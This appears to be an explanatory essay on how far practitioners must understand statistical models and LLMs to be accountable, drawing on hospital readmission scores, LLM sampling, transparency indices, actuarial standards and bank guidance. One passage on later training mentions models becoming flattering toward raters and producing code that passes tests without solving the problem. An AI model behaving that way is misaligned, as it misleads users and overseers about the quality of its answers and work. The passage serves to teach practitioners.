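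Because the loss is a total, small groups have little influence on it. If dialysis patients account for 200 of the admissions, the model can be badly wrong about them and the total will hardly change. An analyst who knows this will check such groups separately.

Suppose training gives the values −3, 0.8 and 1.2. Each extra admission then multiplies the odds of a return by e^0.8, or about 2.2, whether it is the patient's second or her eighth. A patient with eight admissions who lives with her family gets a probability of 0.97, even if the training data contained nobody like her. Living alone multiplies the odds by the same factor for a patient of thirty as for one of ninety, because the formula has no term that lets the factor vary with age. The parameters describe associations, so the 1.2 does not mean that the hospital could reduce a patient's risk by arranging for her to live with someone.

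A patient who had two admissions in the past year and lives alone has log-odds of −3 + 0.8 × 2 + 1.2 × 1 = −0.2. The program converts log-odds *x* into a probability by calculating 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), which gives 0.45 for this patient.

That is the score if the run went as intended. If a clerk left the "lives alone" field blank, and the code treats a blank as "no", her log-odds fall to −1.4 and her probability to 0.20. A statistician who knows only the algorithm, which hasn't changed, would have no reason to suspect the error. One who has read the code could predict that patients with incomplete records will get scores that are too low, but would need the record of the run to know that this patient was affected.

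### The threshold and the decision

To decide whether the ward should phone a patient, the hospital needs a *threshold*, the probability above which a patient gets a call. With a probability of 0.45, this patient gets a call if the threshold is 0.4 but not if it is 0.5, although nothing about her or the model has changed.

The most important value judgment is usually in the threshold, and one can work out what that judgment is. Let *W* be the loss from a wasted call to a patient who would have stayed well anyway, and *M* the loss from missing a patient who comes back. For a patient who has probability *p* of coming back, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*W* from calling and *pM* from not calling. Calling is better when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*W*, that is, when *p* is above *W* / (*W* + *M*).

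A threshold of 0.5 is therefore right only if a missed return is exactly as bad as a wasted call. A threshold of 0.4 makes it one and a half times as bad. Neither seems reasonable when a call takes ten minutes and a missed patient can end up in intensive care. If the hospital thinks a missed return is 19 times as bad, the threshold should be 0.05, and with this model the ward would have to ring everyone except patients who had no admissions in the past year and live with somebody. (The calculation assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that a call prevents the return. If calls often fail, *M* should be smaller.)

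Statistical software often turns probabilities into yes-or-no labels at 0.5 unless the user sets another value, so an analyst who never chose a threshold may still have used one. If so, she has unknowingly judged how serious false positives are relative to false negatives, and she would have trouble defending that judgment to a patient's family.

Other stages contain value judgments too. The statistician predicted returns rather than deaths or suffering, probably because the hospital already counts returns. She also gave each admission equal weight in the loss. These choices are harder to notice than a threshold because nobody has to revisit them when the model goes into use. The parameters, by contrast, leave her only technical choices once she has fixed the data, the target, the form of the model and the loss.

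The ward's use of the score can also cause problems. If the nurses have time for only ten calls a day, they will probably ring the ten patients with the highest scores, so the same patient might get a call on a quiet Sunday but not on a busy Friday. If the calls work, the patients they helped will appear in next year's records as people who did not come back. If a statistician retrains the model on those records, it will score such patients as low-risk, and the ward may stop phoning the people who benefited.

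### How an LLM chooses the next token

An LLM goes through similar stages, but with a different target. Before training, software splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives each a number. The developers train the model to predict the next token from the ones before it. The loss is again log loss, −ln of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For example, given "the patient was" in a medical textbook, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the loss is small if it gave the textbook's next token a high probability.

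Knowing about tokens helps predict some of a model's errors. The model does not receive individual letters, which is a large part of why earlier LLMs were bad at counting the letters in a word. Many systems also split long numbers into chunks of up to three digits, which makes it harder to line up the digits of two numbers for addition.

When someone uses the trained model, it takes all the text so far and calculates a number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary, which often contains more than 100,000 tokens. A higher logit means a more likely token. The software turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula. For a token with logit *z*, it calculates e^(*z*/*T*) and divides the result by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. *T* is the *temperature*, a setting the user or supplier chooses.

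Suppose the text so far is "The patient came back after", and only three tokens are possible: "seven" with logit 2, "ten" with logit 1 and "thirty" with logit 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the probabilities in the middle row.

| Temperature | "seven" | "ten" | "thirty" |
|---|---|---|---|
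| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called *sampling*. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. At temperature 1, about one run in three will continue with something other than "seven". A lower temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest logit.

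Each token the software draws becomes part of the input for later tokens. If it wrongly draws "ten", the rest of the report will probably be consistent with a ten-day gap, so it won't contain a contradiction that might have alerted the reader. Lowering the temperature makes the output more repeatable but not more accurate. If the patient in fact came back after ten days, temperature 0 produces the wrong number every time, and some users may mistake that consistency for reliability.

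### Why fluent text can be false

All three continuations are good English, but at most one is true. The training loss measures how well the model predicts text that people wrote, and doesn't measure whether a statement is true. Models still get many facts right because people write true things often enough that the most probable continuation is frequently correct. For example, thousands of documents name the capital of France, and nearly all of them give the same answer.

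The training data contain millions of references, so the model has ample evidence of what one looks like: surnames, a year, a plausible title and a journal. But they may contain only one or two mentions of a particular obscure article, or none. The model can then produce a correctly formatted reference to an article that does not exist. The invented references in Deloitte's report look like this sort of failure.

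A model produces true and false sentences by the same process, so fluency is poor evidence that a sentence is correct. This is hard to get used to because a confident, detailed answer from a human author often does indicate knowledge. A practitioner who understands the process can predict that errors are more likely in names, figures, quotations and citations, on subjects people have written little about, and on events after the training data end. She can spend her time checking these rather than the general background, which is more likely to be right.

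### Later training, hidden instructions, retrieval and tools

A model that has learned only to continue text might answer a question with more questions, so developers train it further to make it a usable assistant. They typically show it examples of good answers, then adjust its parameters to make highly rated outputs more likely. The ratings can come from people, from another model that imitates people's ratings, or, for mathematics and code, from a program that checks the result.

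This later training can make false statements less common, for instance when raters reward a model for admitting that it has no answer. It also changes the target from "what would come next" to "what would get a good rating", and a practitioner can predict failures from that change. If raters like agreeable answers, the model will become more agreeable, so an analyst who reveals that she hopes her effect is real should discount a yes when she asks whether it is. If a program rates code by running tests, training can reward code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Much of the value judgment in an LLM comes from the ratings and the instructions the raters followed. The supplier's decision about how cautious a medical answer should be is much like the hospital's choice of threshold, except that nobody at the hospital took part in it.

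The model also receives more text than the user typed. The supplier, or a company that has built a product on the supplier's model, usually places instructions before the user's question, which developers call a *system prompt*. An instruction to keep answers short may be why an answer lacks a warning about small samples. Zhu (2026), in *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?*, calls everything around the LLM the *harness*, including instructions, tools, memory and the controls on what it may execute. Because the harness determines what information the model receives and what it can do, two products built on the same LLM can behave quite differently, and a statistician who has tested one should not assume that her results apply to the other.

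*Retrieval* is one common part of a harness. Software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the text before the model answers. This helps with obscure and recent facts, because the model can draw on the retrieved passages. But the answer then depends on what the search returns. If the hospital's collection still contains a discharge guideline from 2019 and the search returns it, the answer may accurately summarize outdated advice. A real citation also doesn't guarantee that the cited document supports the sentence, so someone has to read the document to check.

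In a *tool call*, the model produces text in a format that the harness recognises as a request to run a program. The harness runs the program and adds the result to the text. If a user asks for 4,817 × 2,936 and the model answers in text alone, it generates the digits as likely tokens from left to right, although the leading digits depend on carries from digits it has not yet written. It can do better by writing out intermediate steps first, and current models often get such calculations right, but a wrong digit looks the same as a right one. If the model instead writes a line of code and the harness runs it, a processor multiplies the numbers exactly and returns 14,142,712 every time.

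A figure computed by code can still be wrong. The program may average the wrong column or silently drop patients with missing dates, and the model may misreport the result in its summary. But an analyst can check for these errors by reading the code and running it again, whereas she has nothing comparable to inspect when the model wrote the number directly. It is therefore worth asking whether executed code produced each figure in an AI-written report.

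Zhu gives an example of a calculation that could be completely correct and still mislead. Someone asks an AI agent whether they sleep longer on days when they walk more. The agent compares daily step counts with sleep the following night and finds a pattern, but the pattern depends on a handful of days with very few steps. The person may have walked little on those days, or may have taken off the watch that counts the steps, and only they can say which. As with the readmission target, the recorded number does not quite measure what the analyst wants to know.

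### Different answers to the same question at temperature 0

The same prompt can produce different texts even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test of this with Qwen3-235B, a large model whose parameters anyone can download. The researchers ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

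All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight answers can account for at most eight of the 80 distinct texts, so most of the variety must have come later.

Part of the cause is how computers round numbers. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

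Thinking Machines Lab found that, when an LLM generates text, the order of addition varies because of how the server groups requests. A server handles requests from many users together in a *batch*, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. This changes the logits very slightly. The change usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is chosen, and the texts diverge from there. Other people's traffic can therefore change a user's answer, although none of their text leaks into it. Many engineers had attributed the varying order to parallel calculations on the chip finishing unpredictably, but the server returns exactly the same results when given exactly the same set of requests.

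When the researchers replaced the relevant calculations with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The repeatable version was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with an improved repeatable version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for similar changes to SGLang, an open-source program for running LLMs. SGLang users can also get repeatable output above temperature 0 by fixing a *seed*, the number that determines the random draws. People who run the model on their own servers can use these options, but customers who reach a model over the internet can use them only if the supplier offers them.

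The figure of 80 texts comes from one model and one prompt that invites a long answer, so it is weak evidence of how often other outputs will vary. A one-word answer has far fewer chances for a near-tie. But an analyst who uses an LLM to sort ten thousand customer comments into themes can expect some borderline comments to change theme if she repeats the job, and the counts to shift a little. She is still responsible for checking how much they shift, even if she sets the temperature to 0. Because outputs can vary at that setting, a record of the prompt and the temperature may not be enough to reproduce one.

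### What users of closed models cannot see

Creel deliberately leaves secrecy aside and examines the opacity that skilled people face even when they have access to the system. A practitioner using a *closed model*, whose supplier keeps the parameters private, faces secrecy first. She may understand how LLMs work in general and still be unable to find out what happened at most of the stages in this one.

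The most common way to release a notable model in 2025 was through an API, which lets customers send inputs and receive outputs without having a copy of the model, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which reports on Stanford's annual AI Index. Developers also rarely share the training code. Buyers therefore tend to judge these models by their observed performance and whatever documentation the supplier provides.

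The most systematic evidence on that documentation comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025). A *foundation model* is a large general-purpose model, such as an LLM, on which others build products. The index scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what each discloses about its main model. The average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. This edition still seems to be the latest, since Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (October 2026) treats it as current. The models it covers, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, are no longer the newest.

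The average was 58 a year earlier, but the fall is hard to interpret. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions that the criteria changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, only nine stayed the same, and several became stricter. But some of the decline is real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power it had used for training, and in 2025 it did not.

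The gaps are worst at the early stages. The companies averaged 15% for disclosing the properties of their training data, such as size, languages and subjects, and eight of the 13 scored zero. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to withhold this information. Without it, a practitioner cannot use the data to predict failures the way the hospital's statistician did with the stroke unit. She can suspect that a model was trained on few documents about, say, Portuguese hospital billing, but she can't look it up.

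Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, scored zero on basic information about the model, a group of indicators covering its size, its architecture and the other models it derives from. This probably matters less than it sounds, because knowing the number of parameters would not help a statistician much in predicting which of her patients the model will get wrong.

The lack of information about testing is more serious. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that would let others reproduce them. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. If the training data included the questions, the model's score partly reflects memorization, and the model will probably do worse on new ones. A buyer who compares two models by their published scores can't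 tell how much of the difference comes from this overlap.

Companies disclosed more about how their models should behave. Anthropic, IBM and AI21 Labs got full marks for a group of indicators that includes the default system prompt for at least one product and access to the intermediate text that some models generate before the answer. Mistral got no marks. Even full marks are of limited help to a hospital that buys from a software firm, because the firm will have added its own instructions. All 13 companies publish a log of changes to their models, but six disclose no versioning protocol, which can make it hard for a customer to know which version produced an output.

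Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, solve part of the problem. The hospital can run one on its own server, keep the same version for as long as it likes, and record its exact inputs and outputs. But it may learn no more about the training data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released their models' parameters, but all three were in the bottom half of the ranking.

The Index measures what companies tell the public, but a customer can sometimes learn more under a contract. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored on average more than twice as high as those that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues think this is because business customers take on some of a model's risks and want assurances. The hospital's statistician could ask a supplier when the training data end, whether those data include any of the test sets cited in its brochure, what instructions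 precede the user's question, and how much notice customers get before the model changes. A supplier may have good commercial reasons for not listing its data sources, but it is hard to think of one for not telling customers when the model will change.

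## How much understanding accountability requires

When the ASA said that understanding how AI generates output is important for accountability, it presumably meant something less than complete understanding. Nobody completely understands how an LLM produces its output, even when the model is open, so if accountability required complete understanding, nobody could answer for anything an LLM produces.

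### The argument behind the ASA's sentence

The ASA does not argue for the sentence, but the reasoning behind it is probably something like this:

1. Anyone who answers for a decision based on an output must be able to judge whether the output justified the decision.
2. To judge this, they must know how the model generated the output.
3. Therefore anyone who answers for the decision must know how the model generated the output.

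Step 1 is hard to deny. If a ward manager can tell a safety committee only that the score was low, she has not justified skipping the phone call. She has to show that a low score was a good enough reason at the time, but not that the decision turned out well, since a good decision can end badly. She can rely on a colleague's tests if she can say why she trusted them.

The dispute is over step 2. Critics usually attack a strong version of it, which requires a practitioner to be able to trace an output through the model from beginning to end.

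### Reliable methods that nobody can explain

Doctors can responsibly prescribe a drug without knowing how it works. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure how lithium stabilizes mood in people with bipolar disorder. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that careful trials can justify prescribing a drug whose mechanism is unknown, and that accuracy can matter more than explanation for AI models too.

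A plausible mechanism can even mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these heartbeats can lead to sudden death. When researchers ran a large randomised trial, patients who took either of two such drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients who took a placebo.

However, a drug trial compares patients who received the drug with patients who did not, so it tests the decision to prescribe. Most tests of a predictive model compare its scores with what happened later, so they don't test the decision to act on those scores. The hospital's readmission scores could be perfectly accurate even if the follow-up calls were useless. London's comparison therefore works best for models whose use has been tested in a trial.

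Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma generalized the argument in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). Their view, computational reliabilism, is that a doctor is justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that usually gives correct results. Evidence of reliability can come from validation, the model's record in use, or experts who know the field, and none of these requires tracing the output through the model. Durán and Jongsma add that a justified belief is not enough to justify an action. A doctor may reasonably believe a model's estimate that a patient has a 10% chance of surviving an operation, but she still has to discuss with the patient whether to operate.

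John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people who demand full transparency from algorithms apply a double standard, because human judgment is opaque too. When a judge refuses bail, we accept an ordinary reason, such as that the defendant missed two earlier hearings, and do not ask what happened in the judge's brain. This is a good argument against requiring someone to trace an output through millions of parameters, but we still need an ordinary reason, and for many models we cannot reliably get one. Human errors also tend to differ from person to person. If one doctor misreads a certain kind of scan, a colleague may catch it, whereas a model with the same flaw will make the error at all 200 hospitals that use it.

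### What tests leave out

Tests cover only the conditions in which someone ran them, and they often include too few people from small groups. Suppose the hospital tests its readmission model on 2,000 admissions, 20 of them dialysis patients, and the model labels all 20 correctly. A model that mislabels 14% of dialysis patients would still get all 20 right about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The statistician has learned little about dialysis patients from this test, so she has to rely on what she knows about how the model handles them.

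A model can also pass its tests and still be dangerous to act on. Rich Caruana and colleagues described such a case in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model, a set of readable rules, included a rule that asthma lowers the risk. The rule held in the records because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well, so more data from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients who most needed intensive care. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because they could not tell what similar patterns it had learned.

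To spot the problem, the researchers needed to know that the prediction depended on asthma and in which direction. They didn't need to understand individual units in a network. They could have learned the same thing about the neural network by changing "asthma" from yes to no in a few records and watching the prediction. But with the readable rules, people could see the problem even if they hadn't thought to test for it.

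A person affected by a decision may need to know whether the model is right in their case, which no test can show. A defendant whom a model labels high-risk gains little from hearing that it is right about 70% of defendants. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) that developers should use interpretable models for such decisions. She pointed out that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones on well-structured data, and that errors in the inputs are hard to find when a score is complicated. If a simple score adds two points for a previous arrest, the defendant can see this and object that the police arrested somebody else with the same name.

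Rudin's advice is good where a simple model works, but nobody has a short formula that can summarise a medical record. For tasks like that, an organisation can protect people by having an official with real authority make the decision again from the original records. That official needs to know the facts of the case more than how the model works.

So step 2 is too strong, but the critics have not shown that testing is enough on its own. Gorst-Rasmussen says that anyone who relies on an accuracy figure is claiming that the new case resembles the tested ones, which raises the question of how they would know. A better version of step 2 would require a practitioner to have evidence that the model is reliable on cases like this one, and to know enough about what its outputs depend on to recognise a case that is different.

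### Owing an account without being able to give one

Even with a weaker step 2, the conclusion that accountability requires understanding is ambiguous. It could mean that people who do not understand a model are not accountable for using it. That rule would be perverse, because managers could escape accountability by learning as little as possible, and suppliers could help them by disclosing nothing.

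The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has rejected this reading. In a 2017 statement on algorithmic transparency and accountability, its US policy council said that institutions should be responsible for decisions made by the algorithms they use, even if they cannot feasibly explain in detail how the algorithms produce their results. The ACM's Technology Policy Council repeated this position in its 2022 principles for responsible algorithmic systems, and added that organisations should answer for the whole system as they deploy it. Under the 2022 principles, if the model and the ward's telephone list together left patients without calls, the hospital could not defend itself by showing that each worked as specified.

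The conclusion could also mean that people who lack understanding are accountable but cannot discharge that accountability. This reading is much more plausible. Just as someone who cannot repay a debt still owes it, a hospital that cannot explain a score still owes the patient's family an account, though it will give them a poor one. On this reading, the ASA and the ACM do not disagree, because the ACM specifies who owes the account and the ASA identifies understanding as something that helps them give it.

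The difference matters more for individuals than for institutions. A hospital can pay compensation and withdraw the model even if nobody there understood it. The statistician has little to offer the family except an explanation, so she needs to find out whether she could give one before the model goes live. If she cannot explain the model's individual scores, she might still recommend it for deciding whom to call first, where a wrong score does little harm, but refuse to recommend it for deciding who gets a bed.

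### Whether seeing a model's workings helps people catch mistakes

In the best-known experiments on this, people who could see how a model worked were, surprisingly, worse at noticing when it went wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reported four preregistered, randomised experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Members of the public estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, with help from a linear regression model.

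In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 participants to five groups of about 250. Four groups saw a model that used either two facts about each apartment (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and that was either "clear", with its coefficients on the screen, or a black box. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight facts, and the models gave the same rounded predictions for all of them, so only the presentation differed.

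After ten practice apartments, each participant assessed twelve new ones. For each, they first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

Participants who saw the clear model with two facts were the best at guessing its predictions, so in one sense they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they did not follow it more closely than other participants did, even though the model was more accurate than they were. On the two unusual apartments, people who saw a clear model were less likely to correct its mistake than people who saw a black box. The two-fact model relied on the number of bathrooms, and people who could see on the screen how much each bathroom added to the price still tended to accept the result.

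The researchers ran the other three experiments to try to explain this. In one, they scaled the prices down to typical US levels, in case New York prices had confused people, and the results were much the same.

In another experiment, participants gave their own estimate before they saw the model. The researchers measured the *weight of advice*, which is how far someone then moved toward the model's prediction, as a share of the gap between that prediction and their first estimate. A person who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.25. The weight was about the same for the clear two-fact model as for the eight-fact black box. But people with clear models corrected the model's mistakes better than those in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had looked at the apartment before the coefficients could distract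 them. That comparison is between separate experiments, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

The final experiment tested the idea of distraction directly. Among participants who saw a note pointing out that an apartment had an unusual combination of features, the clear model's disadvantage essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the extra detail had probably overloaded people and made them overlook what was odd about the apartment.

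These results predate the routine use of LLMs, and the participants were lay people paid $2.50 for the first experiment. A statistician with an afternoon to study a regression would probably do better. The results are still a reason not to treat access to a model's workings as proof that someone understands where it fails. Being able to predict the model's answer did not help people see that it was wrong. Warning them about unusual cases did help, but giving that warning requires knowing which cases lie outside the model's range, which is a different kind of knowledge.

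### What US actuaries have to understand

American actuaries, who calculate insurance premiums, reserves and pension costs, have a professional standard that sets out how well they need to understand the models they use. The Actuarial Standards Board began work on models in the late 1990s, when actuaries who set premiums for hurricane and earthquake cover had to rely on models built by other specialists. It adopted *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56, Modeling* in December 2019, after four public drafts. The standard covers work from October 2020 onwards in which relying on a model materially affects someone.

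Under Section 3.2, an actuary who gives an opinion on a model or communicates its results should understand the model's "basic operations, important dependencies, and major sensitivities". A dependency is something the output relies on, such as another model's forecast of inflation. A sensitivity is how much the output changes when an input does. For a pension model, she should know whether lowering the assumed interest rate by one percentage point raises the cost by 2% or by 20%. She should also understand the known weaknesses of the assumptions and methods, and any limits of data or time that could stop the model from serving its purpose.

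Section 3.2 requires an actuary to know a model's flaws and to have a basic understanding of how it works, but not to read the code or explain individual outputs. Most of its items concern what could go wrong, so it is closer to the ASA's Guidelines, which require understanding a method's limitations, than to the ASA's AI statement.

Section 3.4 covers models built by someone else, such as a vendor or a colleague. If the actuary has limited ability to get information about the model or to understand its underlying workings, she should disclose how far she relied on it. She should also make a "reasonable attempt" to gain a basic understanding of four things:

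- what the developer originally intended the model for;
- how it operates in general;
- its major sensitivities and dependencies;
- its key strengths and limitations.

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Proposed Actuarial Standard of Practice* (2013) was more lenient than the final version. Under the proposal, an actuary with limited ability to understand another person's model might not have needed to apply the guidance in full, and had to disclose a departure only if it was material. The final version requires her to disclose her reliance on the model and make practical efforts to follow the rest of the standard. This is better for clients, who can at least learn that their actuary relied on a model she had limited ability to understand.

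It is unclear what an actuary should do if the reasonable attempt fails. Section 3.2 states that the actuary "should understand" the model and makes no exception for one who has tried and failed. On a strict reading, an actuary who has asked the supplier about major sensitivities, received no answer and found none by testing should not report the results. On a lenient reading, section 3.4 governs the use of other people's models instead, and she may report the results if she discloses her reliance. The lenient reading seems to fit the text better, since section 3.4 asks only for practical efforts to comply with the other sections, but it makes the client's protection depend heavily on how frank the disclosure is.

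### A commercial LLM under the actuarial standard

Suppose an insurer has 50,000 open injury claims, and an actuary uses a supplier's LLM to read the case notes and mark each claim as likely or unlikely to need surgery. The insurer sets aside $45,000 for a claim likely to need surgery and $5,000 for any other. The board's definition of a model includes non-quantitative concepts, so the standard most likely applies.

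A statistician using an LLM learns almost nothing from its supplier's intended purpose, because the supplier intends it for nearly everything. If she were using a hurricane model that its developers built for wooden houses in Florida, she would know to be careful with concrete flats in Texas. With an LLM, she has to define her own purpose and find her own evidence that the model is good enough for it.

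She can learn in an hour how LLMs work in general. She will then know that a fluent justification for a label may be false, but this will not help her predict which back injuries the model will mislabel. She can therefore satisfy this item in section 3.4 for an LLM while learning very little.

Sensitivities are the most useful item and the hardest. A pension model has a list of numerical inputs, and the actuary can vary each one. An LLM's input is text, which she can vary in endless ways, including the wording of the question, the order of the options and the length of the note. Suppose she runs 1,000 notes twice, asking first whether surgery is likely and then whether the claimant will need an operation. With the second wording, 30 labels change from unlikely to likely and 10 change the other way, a net shift of 2%. Over 50,000 claims, that adds 1,000 expected operations and, at an extra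 $40,000 each, $40 million in reserves. She has found a major sensitivity without the supplier's help, but she can't be sure she has found all of them.

Part of that shift may have nothing to do with the wording. One test the Actuarial Standards Board suggests is to reconcile a run with earlier runs, given what has changed in the data, assumptions or formulas. But an LLM's output can differ even when she has changed nothing, so she should also run the first wording twice to see how many labels change.

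The duty to understand a model's "known" weaknesses depends on who knows them. A supplier may know that its model has a problem with medical abbreviations that customers have not found. An actuary using the model can hardly be at fault for not knowing what the supplier did not disclose. But if she knows that the supplier withholds such information, she should report that as a known limitation.

The disclosure rule works best for LLMs. The actuary could write that she relied on a named version of a supplier's model, that she could not examine its training data, that rewording the question moved the reserve by $40 million, and that two nurses read 1,000 of the notes and agreed with the model on a stated share of them. Those details would be useful to a reader. A general statement that the firm used AI tools and a professional reviewed the results might be defensible under the lenient reading,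 but the reader would learn hardly anything from it.

### The US bank regulators in 2011 and 2026

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, joint guidance to banks on understanding their models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists fifteen years of supervisory experience and advances in modelling among their reasons.

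| | 2011 (SR 11-7) | 2026 (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Complex quantitative methods; not simple arithmetic, or rule-based software with no such theory behind it |
| Which banks | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
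| Periodic review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Who validates | Generally people who neither built nor use the model | Rigour matters more than the organisation chart |
| Suppliers' models | Require evidence, test results and stated limitations from the supplier | Develop an understanding of the model and monitor its results |
| Generative AI | Not addressed | Out of scope |

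*Effective challenge* is a central idea in both versions. It means critical analysis by competent and objective people who have enough influence to get a model changed. In 2011 the agencies also wanted banks to document their models in enough detail for outsiders to understand how they operate (Federal Reserve, *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2011).

The agencies in effect addressed step 2 of the ASA's argument when they described validation. In 2011 they named three core elements: reviewing the model's *conceptual soundness*, meaning its design, its assumptions and the reasons for choosing its variables; monitoring the model in use; and comparing its outputs with what later happened. A bank that could show only good results had therefore completed only part of the validation. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), which reproduces the 2011 advice, recommends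 checking how outputs respond to small changes in the inputs, and varying several inputs together to reveal unexpected interactions.

The 2026 version still includes conceptual soundness, but the agencies now write that evaluating the underlying theory may be important for some models, while interpretability measures or comparison with other models "may be more practical" for others. This is closer to Durán and Jongsma's position. It is probably realistic for a neural network that detects fraud, which has no economic theory to evaluate.

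Comparison with other models is a poor substitute for understanding. In the 2011 advice, the FDIC cautions that a close match with a benchmark can give a bank false comfort. This caution applies even more when two suppliers have trained their models on much the same data, because the models may then make the same mistakes.

The earlier advice on vendors' models was firmer. The OCC (2011) said banks should require vendors to explain a product's components, design and intended use, and vendors should say where using it may be problematic. A bank that could not see the code might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. It was also supposed to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible and plan for the vendor going out of business.

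In 2026 the agencies concede that a bank may never receive the vendor's code, data or methodology. They still consider it sound practice to develop an understanding of the vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance. They do not explain how a bank can understand development data it cannot obtain. They have also dropped the sentence about requiring evidence from vendors, which bank staff could quote in negotiations.

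The Federal Reserve also states that supervisors will not criticize a bank for not following the 2026 guidance, although the agencies may act on unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor model management.

### Generative AI, outside the guidance

The three agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 in a footnote because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". They left banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management. Other kinds of AI, such as a neural network that scores loan applications, are still covered. The 2011 definition also fit LLMs poorly because it required quantitative output. It could have covered an LLM that returns a credit score, but not one that writes a memo recommending a loan.

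As a result, the most detailed official advice on understanding bank models omits the models that banks find hardest to understand. Their novelty is a weak reason to leave them out, because a bank that buys a new and poorly understood kind of model has more need than usual to ask what the model's outputs depend on. Novelty is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, which might soon be out of date.

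The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, promised a request for information on banks' use of AI. By June, examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and questioning them about vendors, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. In October, examiners were also asking whether banks could track and audit the decisions of AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

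Following an executive order, the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners on 4 November 2026. The framework covers generative and agentic AI, which the OCC calls "super intelligence", and imposes no new requirements on banks (National Law Review, *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, 2026). Its most useful idea for practitioners is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure or misuse grow. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts (OCC, 2026).

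The same principle is a sensible way to decide how much understanding is enough. The actuary whose LLM moves reserves by $40 million needs to know a great deal about what changes its labels. If she used the same LLM to tidy the grammar of her report, reading the result would be enough. But the information is no easier to get when the stakes are high. In a survey of bank staff who manage model risk, ProSight (2026), a financial industry association, found that only 2% thought vendors did very well or extremely well at describing the black-box parts of their models. Yet 96% said their institution had ended no vendor relationships over such deficiencies in three years. The survey took place before April 2026, so banks tolerated these deficiencies even while the firmer advice was in force.

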